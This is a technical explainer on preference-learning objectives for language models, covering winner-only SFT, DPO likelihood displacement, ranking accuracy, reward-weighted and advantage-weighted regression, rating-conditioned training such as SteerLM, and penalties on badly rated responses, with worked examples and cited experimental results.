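The same holds for single tokens. *SRFT* (2025) points out that the SFT gradient raises the probability of the target token and lowers that of every other token in the vocabulary. A token from the rejected response becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one, and good alternatives to the target become less likely for the same reason.

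Training on the preferred response can even make the rejected one more likely if the two share wording. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "The capital of Australia is" with probability 0.1, and then "Canberra" with probability 0.5 or "Sydney" with probability 0.4. The full answers then have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04. Training on the correct answer might raise the probability of the opening to 0.3 and of "Canberra" to 0.7, and lower that of "Sydney" to 0.2. The correct answer's probability rises to 0.21, but the wrong answer's also rises, to 0.06. The extra probability comes from answers that open differently.

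Finally, the loss doesn't reflect how strong the preference was. If response A won a comparison, the loss is the same whether 51 or 99 out of 100 raters would have preferred it. Repeated comparisons of the same pair would reveal the difference, but *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) notes that the vast majority of datasets have a single rater or give only the aggregate verdict. DPO in its usual form has the same weakness.

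### The distribution of winners

Winners nevertheless carry some information about preference, because better responses win more often and so turn up more often among them. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, work out how much. Suppose both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, and write w(y) for the chance that y beats another response from that policy, counting a comparison of y with itself as a half. The winners then follow

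π_win(y|x) = 2 · π_ref(y|x) · w(y)

The factor of 2 appears because half of all sampled responses win. SFT on the winners converges to this distribution, just as SFT on filtered responses converges to π_kept.

In the running example, suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or 97 per cent of the time. A's average chance of winning is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.97, or about 0.79. The last column of the table gives the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 with the Bradley–Terry scores as the reward. DPO would reach this optimum with unlimited comparisons and a perfect fit.

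| Response | Reference probability | Average chance of winning, w | Winner-only target | Target ÷ reference | DPO optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.025 |

B remains the most likely response under the winner-only target, although raters prefer A to it four times out of five. The ratios to the reference still put the three responses in the right order, but they reflect the preference only weakly. Odds of 4 to 1 in A's favour raise A's probability relative to B's by a factor of only 1.41, whereas the DPO optimum at β = 1 applies the full factor of 4, and a smaller β would apply more. Even if every rater preferred A to B, the winner-only target would still give A only 0.36 and B 0.52, because w can't exceed 1 and so no response can more than double its probability.

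Winner-only training weights each response by 2w, which equals 1 + 2(w − ½). The weakness comes from the constant 1, which amounts to SFT on unfiltered samples from the reference policy and only pulls the model back towards that policy. The second term, 2(w − ½), reflects the preference. For A, B and C, w − ½ is +0.29, +0.06 and −0.29, so this term pushes C's probability down.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, found the same quantity inside DPO. They prove that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first, a point-wise term, is −β times the average of (w(y) − ½) · log π(y|x). The second is a regulariser that keeps the policy near the reference regardless of which response won. Winner-only training and DPO share a preference signal, but the developer can weaken the pull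 towards the reference in DPO by lowering β, while its strength is fixed in winner-only training.

Zhang and Ranganath also derive how often the trained model would beat the model it started from:

win rate = 0.5 + 2 × the variance of w under the starting model, averaged over prompts

In the example, the variance of w is about 0.045 and winner-only training reaches a win rate of 59 per cent. Against the same raters, the thumbs-up filter from the previous section would reach about 62 per cent, the DPO optimum at β = 1 69 per cent, and a policy that always answers A 79 per cent. If the starting model's answers are all about equally good, the variance is close to zero and winner-only training barely improves on the starting model. If no two responses tie and the better one always wins, w is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its variance is then 1/12 and the win rate is two-thirds, the highest that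 best-of-two selection can reach.

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, SFT on winners did about as well as the formula predicts. The formula predicts better results for reinforcement learning and for DPO with weak regularisation, but both fell well short of them. Replacing the learned reward model with the exact judge that had labelled the data did not help reinforcement learning, so Zhang and Ranganath blame the difficulty of the optimisation.

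The calculation favors winner-only training by assuming many pairs per prompt, so that A's extra wins show up in the data. Preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, so the model has to learn the pattern from other prompts.

### Training on winners raised the losers too

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two model responses. They also tracked the log-probabilities of the rejected responses, which the model never trained on. These rose along with the log-probabilities of the preferred responses and sometimes exceeded them.

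Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in both responses' probabilities to the lack of a penalty on rejected responses. Their remedy, ORPO, adds this penalty to the SFT loss through a pair-wise term that raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. However, OPT-350M had not yet learned to hold a conversation, and both responses in each pair are conversational. Much of the joint rise may therefore reflect the shift from web text to dialogue, which any SFT on dialogue would produce.

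*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same joint rise in two larger models, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. The Pythia experiment used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, and the Mistral experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models with judgements by GPT-4. The Mistral model had already gone through SFT on dialogue, so a change of genre is a less likely explanation for its result. The paper adds that a third group, working on reasoning tasks, observed the effect at about the same time. All of this evidence dates from 2024 and comes from models with at most a few billion parameters.

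The joint rise follows from how a model's parameters serve many responses at once. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small SFT step of size η on the winner changes the loser's log-probability by about

η · ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product. It is positive when the changes that make the winner more likely also make the loser more likely, as with two replies in the same style or with the same opening.

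### What a negative gradient adds

Tajwar and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which ingredients of preference training matter. In one part of their study, they compared methods that all learn from the same fixed responses, so the methods differ mainly in whether they use a negative gradient. Three of them don't: SFT on preferred responses, SFT on best-of-n selections, and a method that weights the likelihood by exponentiated reward. The two that use a negative gradient are DPO and IPO, a related pair-wise loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios.

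In one simple task, a policy wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and received a known reward. When the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, IPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the methods without a negative gradient. Tajwar and colleagues then added a term to the best-of-n loss that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses. This change alone closed the gap to IPO, which is the study's clearest evidence that the negative gradient itself helps. When the best responses were already likely under the reference policy, IPO's lead was smaller, and in a simpler task with one-token responses, best-of-n did better than IPO.

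Tests with language models and artificial rewards gave the same pattern. When raters always preferred the shorter response, DPO produced much shorter responses than SFT on the preferred responses. When they preferred whichever response was closer to the average length of 203 tokens, which the model tended to produce anyway, the two methods performed about equally well. On AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO raised the score from a separate reward model, used in place of human judgement, more than SFT did. The gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses widened under DPO and stayed near zero under SFT.

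This dependence on the starting point is to be expected from the winner-only target. If the best response starts with a probability of 0.3, doubling that probability may make it the most likely answer, but if it starts at 0.001, one round of winner-only training leaves it rare.

Tajwar and colleagues explain the difference in speed with two versions of the KL divergence between the policy π and an ideal policy q. SFT and its weighted variants minimise the forward divergence, KL(q ‖ π), which is large when π gives very little probability to a response that is likely under q. They call such objectives mode-covering, because the policy has to spread its probability over all the good responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ q), which is large when π gives substantial probability to responses that are unlikely under q. This objective is mode-seeking,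 because concentrating on some of the good responses adds little to the divergence. DPO does not exactly minimise either divergence, but they show that when it lowers the probability of dispreferred responses, that probability goes disproportionately to responses that are already likely under the policy.

In the running example, suppose q is the DPO optimum in the table, the policy starts at the reference, and each response has its own raw score. A small step on the forward divergence changes the scores of A, B and C in proportion to +0.40, −0.13 and −0.28. For the reverse divergence, the proportions are +0.35, +0.19 and −0.54. The reverse divergence lowers C about twice as strongly. It also temporarily raises B, even though B already has more probability than q gives it, because lowering C matters more at this point. Both versions reach q after enough steps, but the difference matters because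 developers usually stop training long before that to avoid overfitting.

### When both likelihoods fall

Pair-wise losses have a failure of their own, and it comes from the same overlap between responses. A DPO step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

⟨g_w, g_w⟩ − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

The first term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The second is the side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response, and it can be larger than the first if the two responses have enough in common. The preferred response then becomes less likely while the DPO loss improves, because the probability of the rejected response falls even faster.

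Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They showed that it happens even in a simple setting, where they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement and allowed one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

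A model represents each token by a vector, and DPO moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors of the two answers, "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels what the words have in common, such as the sense of refusal, so the remaining direction can favour tokens with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO, aiming only to teach them to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request in the training set. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and DPO had to push one refusal down in favour of the other. The refusal rate fell from 74.4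 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two responses. It has the same form as the expression above with the sign reversed, so a high score means the preferred response is likely to become less probable. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The researchers suggest displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

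The effect also occurs in large models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that during DPO, the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses both dropped steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the preferred responses were of high quality. Tajwar and colleagues saw both likelihoods fall in Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, but in Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to the more distinct responses in UltraFeedback, which may pair an answer from GPT-4 with one from a weaker model.

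Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the regulariser in their version of the DPO loss. The regulariser would determine the absolute probabilities if it were computed over all possible responses, but developers compute it only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't stop both responses' scores from falling together. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate, because the DPO loss can improve while the model gets worse if probability moves to bad responses that appear in no pair.

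Later work examines where the lost probability goes and why the rejected response has so much influence. Cutting a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 changes its log-probability by 2.3, as much as raising another response from 0.1 to certainty. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can therefore dominate the loss, and reports that probability shifts towards responses outside the training data. Ren and Sutherland had called one form of this the squeezing effect. As *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes it, the probability taken from other responses moves to the output the model was most confident in before the update. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that pushing down an already very unlikely rejected response teaches the model little more and makes the squeezing worse. It proposes weakening the negative gradient only for such responses, since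 other rejected responses remain informative.

NVIDIA's first remedy was to add the plain SFT loss on the preferred responses to DPO, with a small weight. This term pushes up the probability of the preferred response regardless of the rejected one, which a pair-wise loss does not do. ORPO uses a similar combination, but it starts with SFT and adds a pair-wise penalty.

NVIDIA also objected that DPO keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses even when the rejected one is only slightly worse, which makes the model "unlearn" good answers. NVIDIA therefore added a stage that trained the model to match the gap between the two log-ratios to the gap between the two rewards. After one round, the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 61.7 to 78.2. The new stage also used a larger dataset, 300,000 examples against 160,000, so the new loss may not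 account for all of the improvement.

### Do preference-trained models rank responses correctly?

A model that has learned from pair-wise training which response is better should give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues use the term "ranking accuracy" for the share of pairs where the model does this. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses alone and found no significant increase in ranking accuracy. This did not surprise them, because such training gives the model no information about the relative quality of the two responses.

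More surprisingly, DPO did little better. The table shows ranking accuracies for two publicly available models before and after DPO. Chen and colleagues averaged each response's log-probabilities over its tokens so that longer responses would not be at a disadvantage.

| Dataset | Tulu 2 7B, SFT | Tulu 2 7B, DPO | Zephyr 7B, SFT | Zephyr 7B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | 51.8% | 51.4% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
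| AlpacaFarm, validation set | 53.2% | 53.4% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

Guessing would do almost as well on the first two datasets. The models ranked the third dataset's pairs correctly, but they also did so before DPO. Even after DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr put the four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt in the right order only 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent before DPO and 4.2 per cent for random ordering.

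Chen and colleagues then tracked the rankings while training three models with DPO on HH-RLHF. For Pythia-2.8B, they report that when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the gap widened in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The reason is the reference policy. If it gives the rejected response a log-probability c higher than the preferred one, the order flips only once the DPO loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.13 when c = 20 and to 0.007 when c = 50. A difference of 20 is not large for responses of several hundred tokens.

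A perfectly trained model would do much better. Chen and colleagues calculated what share of AlpacaFarm pairs, each judged by four raters, a model at the exact DPO optimum would rank correctly. The median over a range of β was 97 per cent for Tulu 2 and 98 per cent for Zephyr. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by the four raters as odds of 999 to 1. Even so, training evidently stops far from the optimum.

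DPO can improve a model even if ranking accuracy stays low, because it aims to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the reference policy, and it can do that without reversing the order of the raw probabilities. For example, the winner-only target in the running example has all three ratios in the right order, but B is still more likely than A. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, it rose together with the win rate while the model was close to the reference policy. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, so a model can get better at ranking the two responses in a pair while its own answers get worse.

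## Can the loss use the size of the rating instead of a cut-off?

Filtering and winner-only training ignore the size of a rating or preference. A point-wise loss can use the whole scale. One option is to multiply each response's log-likelihood by a weight that grows with its rating. Another is to include the rating in the model's input during training, then set it to the highest rating when the model is in use.

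### Weights from rewards

The most direct option is to weight each response by its reward, which makes the loss for one response −r(x,y) · log π(y|x). If the responses come from the reference policy, training converges to a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · r(x,y). In the running example, filtering on single thumbs-up ratings has the same target. A response with a 70 per cent chance of approval counts as 0.7 of an example on average under the filter, and weighting by the average rating makes it count as 0.7 every time, which removes the randomness of selection without changing the target.

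A sharper choice of weight is exp(r(x,y)/β). The target policy is then proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. In principle, a developer can therefore sample once from the reference policy, run weighted SFT on the samples, and reach the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The idea came from robotics, where a physical machine can't try random movements until something works. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) turned the problem into a regression that weights each action by a transformed reward. In the form later work uses, the policy produces a batch of actions, each action gets the weight exp(return/β), and training fits a new policy to the weighted batch. The return is the total reward that follows the action. As with repeated filtering,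 the effect compounds over rounds, so k ideal rounds are equivalent to one round with β/k.

Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, applied exponentiated rewards to machine translation and speech recognition. Each input had a known correct output, and the reward was minus the edit distance from it, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. They sampled outputs in proportion to the exponentiated reward and trained on them with the ordinary likelihood loss, so no example needed a weight. With β = 1, an output one edit away from the correct one appears about 37 per cent as often. The method did notably better than training on the correct outputs alone. Chat prompts have no single correct response to measure distance from, so alignment methods usually weight samples from a model instead.

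### Adding a constant to every reward

The best policy doesn't depend on where a rating scale starts. If every reward in the running example rises by 1, A is still 0.2 better than B, and the KL-regularised objective has the same optimum. But the linear weights change from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to 1.9, 1.7 and 1.1, which are proportionally much closer together.

| Weight | A | B | C | Average chance of a good rating |
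|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| r | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| r + 1 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| r + 9 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| exp(r/0.2), with or without a constant added to r | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Adding a constant c to every reward pulls the model back towards the reference policy, like the constant 1 in the winner-only weights. It adds c · KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss, plus a term that does not depend on π. Zhu and colleagues add this kind of penalty on purpose in anchored fine-tuning. A developer who uses ratings from 1 to 7 directly as weights adds it by accident, because the worst response gets a seventh of the weight of the best, whereas on a scale from 0 to 6 it would get none. Subtracting a constant sharpens the target until the lowest weight reaches zero. Beyond that point, some weights are negative and the loss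 lowers the probability of those responses.

Exponential weights are more robust to a shift that affects all prompts equally. With β = 0.2, adding 1 to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(5), about 148. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and does not change the target.

Offsets that differ between prompts cause the trouble. Suppose raters like one question so much that they give every answer to it an extra point. Each of those answers counts 148 times as much as an equally good answer to another question. A model that could fit every prompt separately would still converge to the right target for each, but a real model shares its parameters between prompts and stops training early, so it mostly learns from the question that raters liked. Dividing each weight by the prompt's normaliser Z(x) removes the problem, because every prompt then has the same total weight on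 average.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler correction. It fits a separate model V to the average reward in each situation and uses the weight exp((r − V)/β). The difference r − V, called the advantage, does not change if the rewards of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount. In the running example V is 0.56, and the weights of A, B and C at β = 0.2 are about 5.5, 2.0 and 0.1. The correction is only approximate because the average weight still varies between prompts. It is 2.1 in this example, but 1 for a prompt whose responses are all equally good. The derivation also contains Z(x), but the final loss leaves it out.

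Peng and colleagues tested AWR on simulated robots and games. On a two-legged walker, reward-weighted regression reached an average return of 406, while AWR reached 5,813. On a simulated humanoid, they reached 509 and 4,996. Removing the baseline V noticeably lowered performance, but so did removing AWR's store of data from earlier rounds, so the baseline accounts for only part of these gaps.

Even with normalised weights, a few responses can dominate training. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 samples have the same reward and one scores 0.8 higher. At β = 0.1, that sample weighs about 2,981 times as much as any other and makes up 75 per cent of the total weight. If the rater or reward model scored it too high by mistake, the policy mostly learns to imitate a response that didn't deserve its score. A larger β evens out the weights but keeps the policy nearer the reference. Peng and colleagues instead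 cap the weights, because very large ones can make the gradients explode. A cap also changes the target. With a maximum of 2 in the running example, A and B get the same weight and the target becomes 0.28, 0.70 and 0.02. The loss then treats all responses that reach the cap alike, as it would with a cut-off.

### Reward-weighted fine-tuning for conversations

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) again uses linear weights, this time to train question-answering agents. Its method, ReFit, multiplies the log-probability of everything the agent wrote in a conversation by the conversation's reward. ReFit has the same justification as filtered SFT, a lower bound on expected reward that holds for any non-negative reward and not just for pass or fail.

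Mukherjee and colleagues note that rewards between 9 and 10 scale the gradient by 10, whereas rewards between 0 and 1 would scale it by 1, and they treat this as a problem of noisy gradients. The r + 9 row in the table shows that the target also moves almost all the way back to the reference policy. Their second method, SWiFt, subtracts the average reward of the samples for each task and divides by their standard deviation. This cancels any constant added to the rewards, but it also gives below-average conversations a negative weight, so the lower bound no longer applies. It also discards part of the information that weighting was supposed to keep, because rewards of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

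The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 tasks from each of six benchmarks. A simulated user posed a problem, encouraged the agent to think more deeply, and asked for a final answer. The agent attempted each task three times at different temperatures, and GPT-4o scored the conversations. All the trained methods used the same sampled conversations. STaR-GATE ran SFT on the highest-scoring ones, and StepDPO built preference pairs at each turn. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on a selection of the twelve tests. In "thinking" mode, the agent had to write out its reasoning in a marked section.

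| Test | Untrained | STaR-GATE | StepDPO | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, thinking | 37.7 | 69.9 | 64.0 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| ARC, standard | 56.5 | 79.7 | 62.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| SciQA, thinking | 49.6 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| MMLU, standard | 30.1 | 68.4 | 52.6 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| MathDial, standard | 0.0 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve tests. ReFit against STaR-GATE is the cleanest comparison of a weight with a cut-off, and ReFit had the higher accuracy in nine tests. Its lead was large in some of the thinking tests but never above 4.5 points in standard mode, where the standard errors are mostly between two and four points. Standardising the rewards made little difference on most benchmarks. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest this is because the optimiser already adapts to the scale of the gradients.

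The gains over the untrained model probably overstate how much the answers improved. On ARC in thinking mode, the share of correct final answers doubled, but GPT-4o's accuracy rating rose only from 7.3 to 8.1 out of 10. Part of the gain may therefore come from stating the answer in the expected form. On MMLU and CoSQL in the same mode, the untrained model scored higher overall than SWiFt, even though SWiFt was trained with that score as its reward.

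### Putting the rating in the input

Conditioning keeps the ordinary SFT loss and changes the input. Each training example shows the model a prompt x and a rating s, followed by a response that received that rating, and the loss is −log π(y|x,s). With responses from the reference policy, Bayes' rule gives the distribution to which the model converges:

π(y|x,s) = π_ref(y|x) · P(s|x,y) / P(s|x)

P(s|x,y) is the chance that response y receives rating s, and P(s|x) is the share of all responses to the prompt that receive that rating. In the running example, asking for a good response gives the same probabilities as filtering, and asking for a bad one gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.34 and 0.61.

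The conditioned model also learns from badly rated text, which filtering would remove. This text can teach it facts, grammar and what to avoid, and the model does not produce such text when the user asks for something good. Shifting the rating scale, for example by adding 1 to every rating, has no effect because it only renames the labels. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes alignment as a whole as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

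Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditioning with filtering, weighting and unlikelihood. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The three aims were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal data such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of the training text. For conditioning, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of all but 1 per cent of these sentences or lines. When generating text, they started from the "good" marker and blocked the "bad" one. They measured general ability mainly by how closely a model's distribution matched GPT-3's.

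| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents with a low average score | Best or second-best at avoiding unwanted text, but the largest loss of general ability on two tasks |
| Conditioning | Mark each low-scoring sentence or line as bad | The only objective with one of the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Lower the probability of each token | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other tasks |
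| Reward-weighted regression | Give each passage a smaller exponential weight | Slight improvement, clear loss of general ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, after subtracting a baseline | Similar to reward-weighted regression |

Conditioning cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated code works, filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat conditioning. Conditioning also worked better when it started early. On personal data, conditioning throughout pretraining reached a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that had half its training without feedback and then 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

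The comparison with filtering is uneven because the filter removed whole documents, while the markers applied to single sentences or lines. The filter could not remove one insult and keep the rest of a good article. Korbak and colleagues also found that conditioning worked much better with markers on segments than on documents, so some of its advantage over filtering may come from the finer labels.

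The poor result for weighting calls for similar caution. For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic and β was 1, so even a sentence certain to be toxic had 37 per cent of the weight of a clean one. For personal data, one email address in a 50-character sentence lowered the reward by 0.02. With β = 10, that sentence kept 99.8 per cent of its weight, so the loss was almost the same as in ordinary pretraining. Korbak and colleagues chose these values by tuning, but we can infer little from such mild weights about how sharper ones would perform.

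A marker in the text can also lose out to the rest of the text. Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts designed to provoke bad output over ten rounds. The conditioned models resisted far better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data, but their scores kept getting worse with no clear plateau. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the weakness of ordinary models with a sum over possible kinds of text f:

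p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Whoever writes the context controls p(f | context), so a few rude sentences can make a rude continuation likely. Supplying f directly removes that factor from the prediction. Castillo and colleagues replace the two markers with 844 features of the upcoming text, such as its topic or tone, and feed them through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. Their 400-million-parameter model was easier to steer and harder to subvert than a conventional model of the same size trained with a matched recipe.

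*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reverses the use of the marker. It inserts a warning marker at random places in unsafe training passages. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations in which the model is likely to produce the marker, thus using the model's own prediction to detect unsafe text.

### Asking for a rating on a scale

Korbak and colleagues' two markers still depend on a threshold. SteerLM, proposed by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, keeps a graded scale for several qualities at once. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, developers first train a model to predict attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. They use it to label existing datasets, then run SFT with the labels written into the input as a string, for example "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0".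 Users can later request the values they want.

NVIDIA reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, compared with 646.25 for Guanaco 65B and 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with reinforcement learning. The models differ in size and origin, so these scores don't isolate the effect of conditioning.

A finer scale lets us ask the model for more than a "good" response. Suppose that in the running example A receives 5 out of 5 with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.05 and C never. The model then produces A with probability 0.71 when asked for a 5, compared with 0.32 when asked for a "good" response. But only one sample in twelve is rated 5, so the model has far fewer examples of a 5 to learn from.

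### When the requested rating is rare

If no response to a prompt earned the requested rating, P(s|x) is zero and the formula for the target is undefined. The model's behaviour then depends on how it generalises from other prompts and ratings. If top ratings come mainly from easy questions, for example, the model may learn that a 5 means a short, simple answer and give one to a hard question. Requesting ratings on several attributes at once makes the problem worse. *HelpSteer* (2023), which applied SteerLM to Llama 2 70B, used a predictor with nine labels, and nine five-level labels have nearly two million possible combinations.

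SFT includes no check that the model's output matches the request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of the original SteerLM and adds a corrective stage, SteerLM 2.0. The trained model generates several responses to a request, a reward model estimates how well each fits the requested attributes, and a KL loss moves the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

The training target also depends on where the responses come from. SteerLM's main stage trains on existing datasets, so its target is a reweighted version of those datasets, not of the reference policy. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM and found that it moved far from the SFT model and reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is. A method that conditioned on written feedback stayed close to the SFT model.

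Written feedback can describe a response in more detail than a number. A redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore put the whole critique in the model's input. Wholly positive critiques may be rare, but the researchers hope the model will combine what it learns from mixed ones, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one.

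They trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers to mathematics problems, with critiques from GPT-5-nano. For each problem the model solved only some of the time, they kept one correct and one incorrect answer. This selection required checking the answers, although the method needs no filter in principle. The trained model clearly responded to the condition, solving 68.5 per cent of MATH500 problems when the input contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained harsh criticism. But its average with praise over five mathematics benchmarks was only 28.8, compared with 27.0 before training and 30.4 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

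Most of the improvement came from repeating the process. Luo and colleagues asked the model for praiseworthy answers, obtained new critiques of them, and trained the model on each answer paired with its critique. Answers that fell short stayed in the data with the criticism they received, so the model could learn that such answers do not earn praise. The average rose to 38.7, about the same as the 38.4 from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that used scores from the same GPT-5-nano critic.

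The model also learns whatever else the critiques mention. When the requested praise included conciseness, answers became shorter each round and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues had to remove conditions about length. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may also learn to follow incorrect ones.

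## How can a badly rated response be used without a better one beside it?

Conditioning uses badly rated responses by teaching the model to write them on request. A more direct use is to make them less likely. DPO does this to the rejected response in every pair, but a user who gives a single answer a thumbs down supplies no preferred response to pair with it. The obvious loss for such an answer is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, +log π(y|x), but minimizing it can ruin the model.

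### Why a plain penalty fails

The SFT loss on a good response reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives that response a probability of 1, but the reversed loss on a bad response has no minimum. It is −2.3 when the bad response has a probability of 0.1, −6.9 at 0.001 and −23 at one in ten billion. Training on good and bad responses can therefore always lower the average loss by making some bad response even less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it.

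*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of the penalty's gradient with respect to π, which is 1/π and so grows without limit as π approaches zero. The effect is milder on the raw scores from which the softmax computes its probabilities. A training step on a response's log-probability moves its raw score with strength 1 − π. For a good response, this strength fades as π approaches 1, so training slows down as it succeeds. For a bad response, it grows as π falls. In the running example, the push on C rises from 0.70 at its starting probability of 0.3 to 0.99 at 0.01, although by then there is little reason to lower the probability further.

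Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline, which they called unlikelihood, that raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. They kept it for a simple task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, but dropped it for summarisation and dialogue because the text it produced there was mostly meaningless. They attribute this to minimising likelihood without constraint. For a forum post about a girlfriend who had not answered her messages, the summary began "girl when" and then repeated "when" almost without a break.

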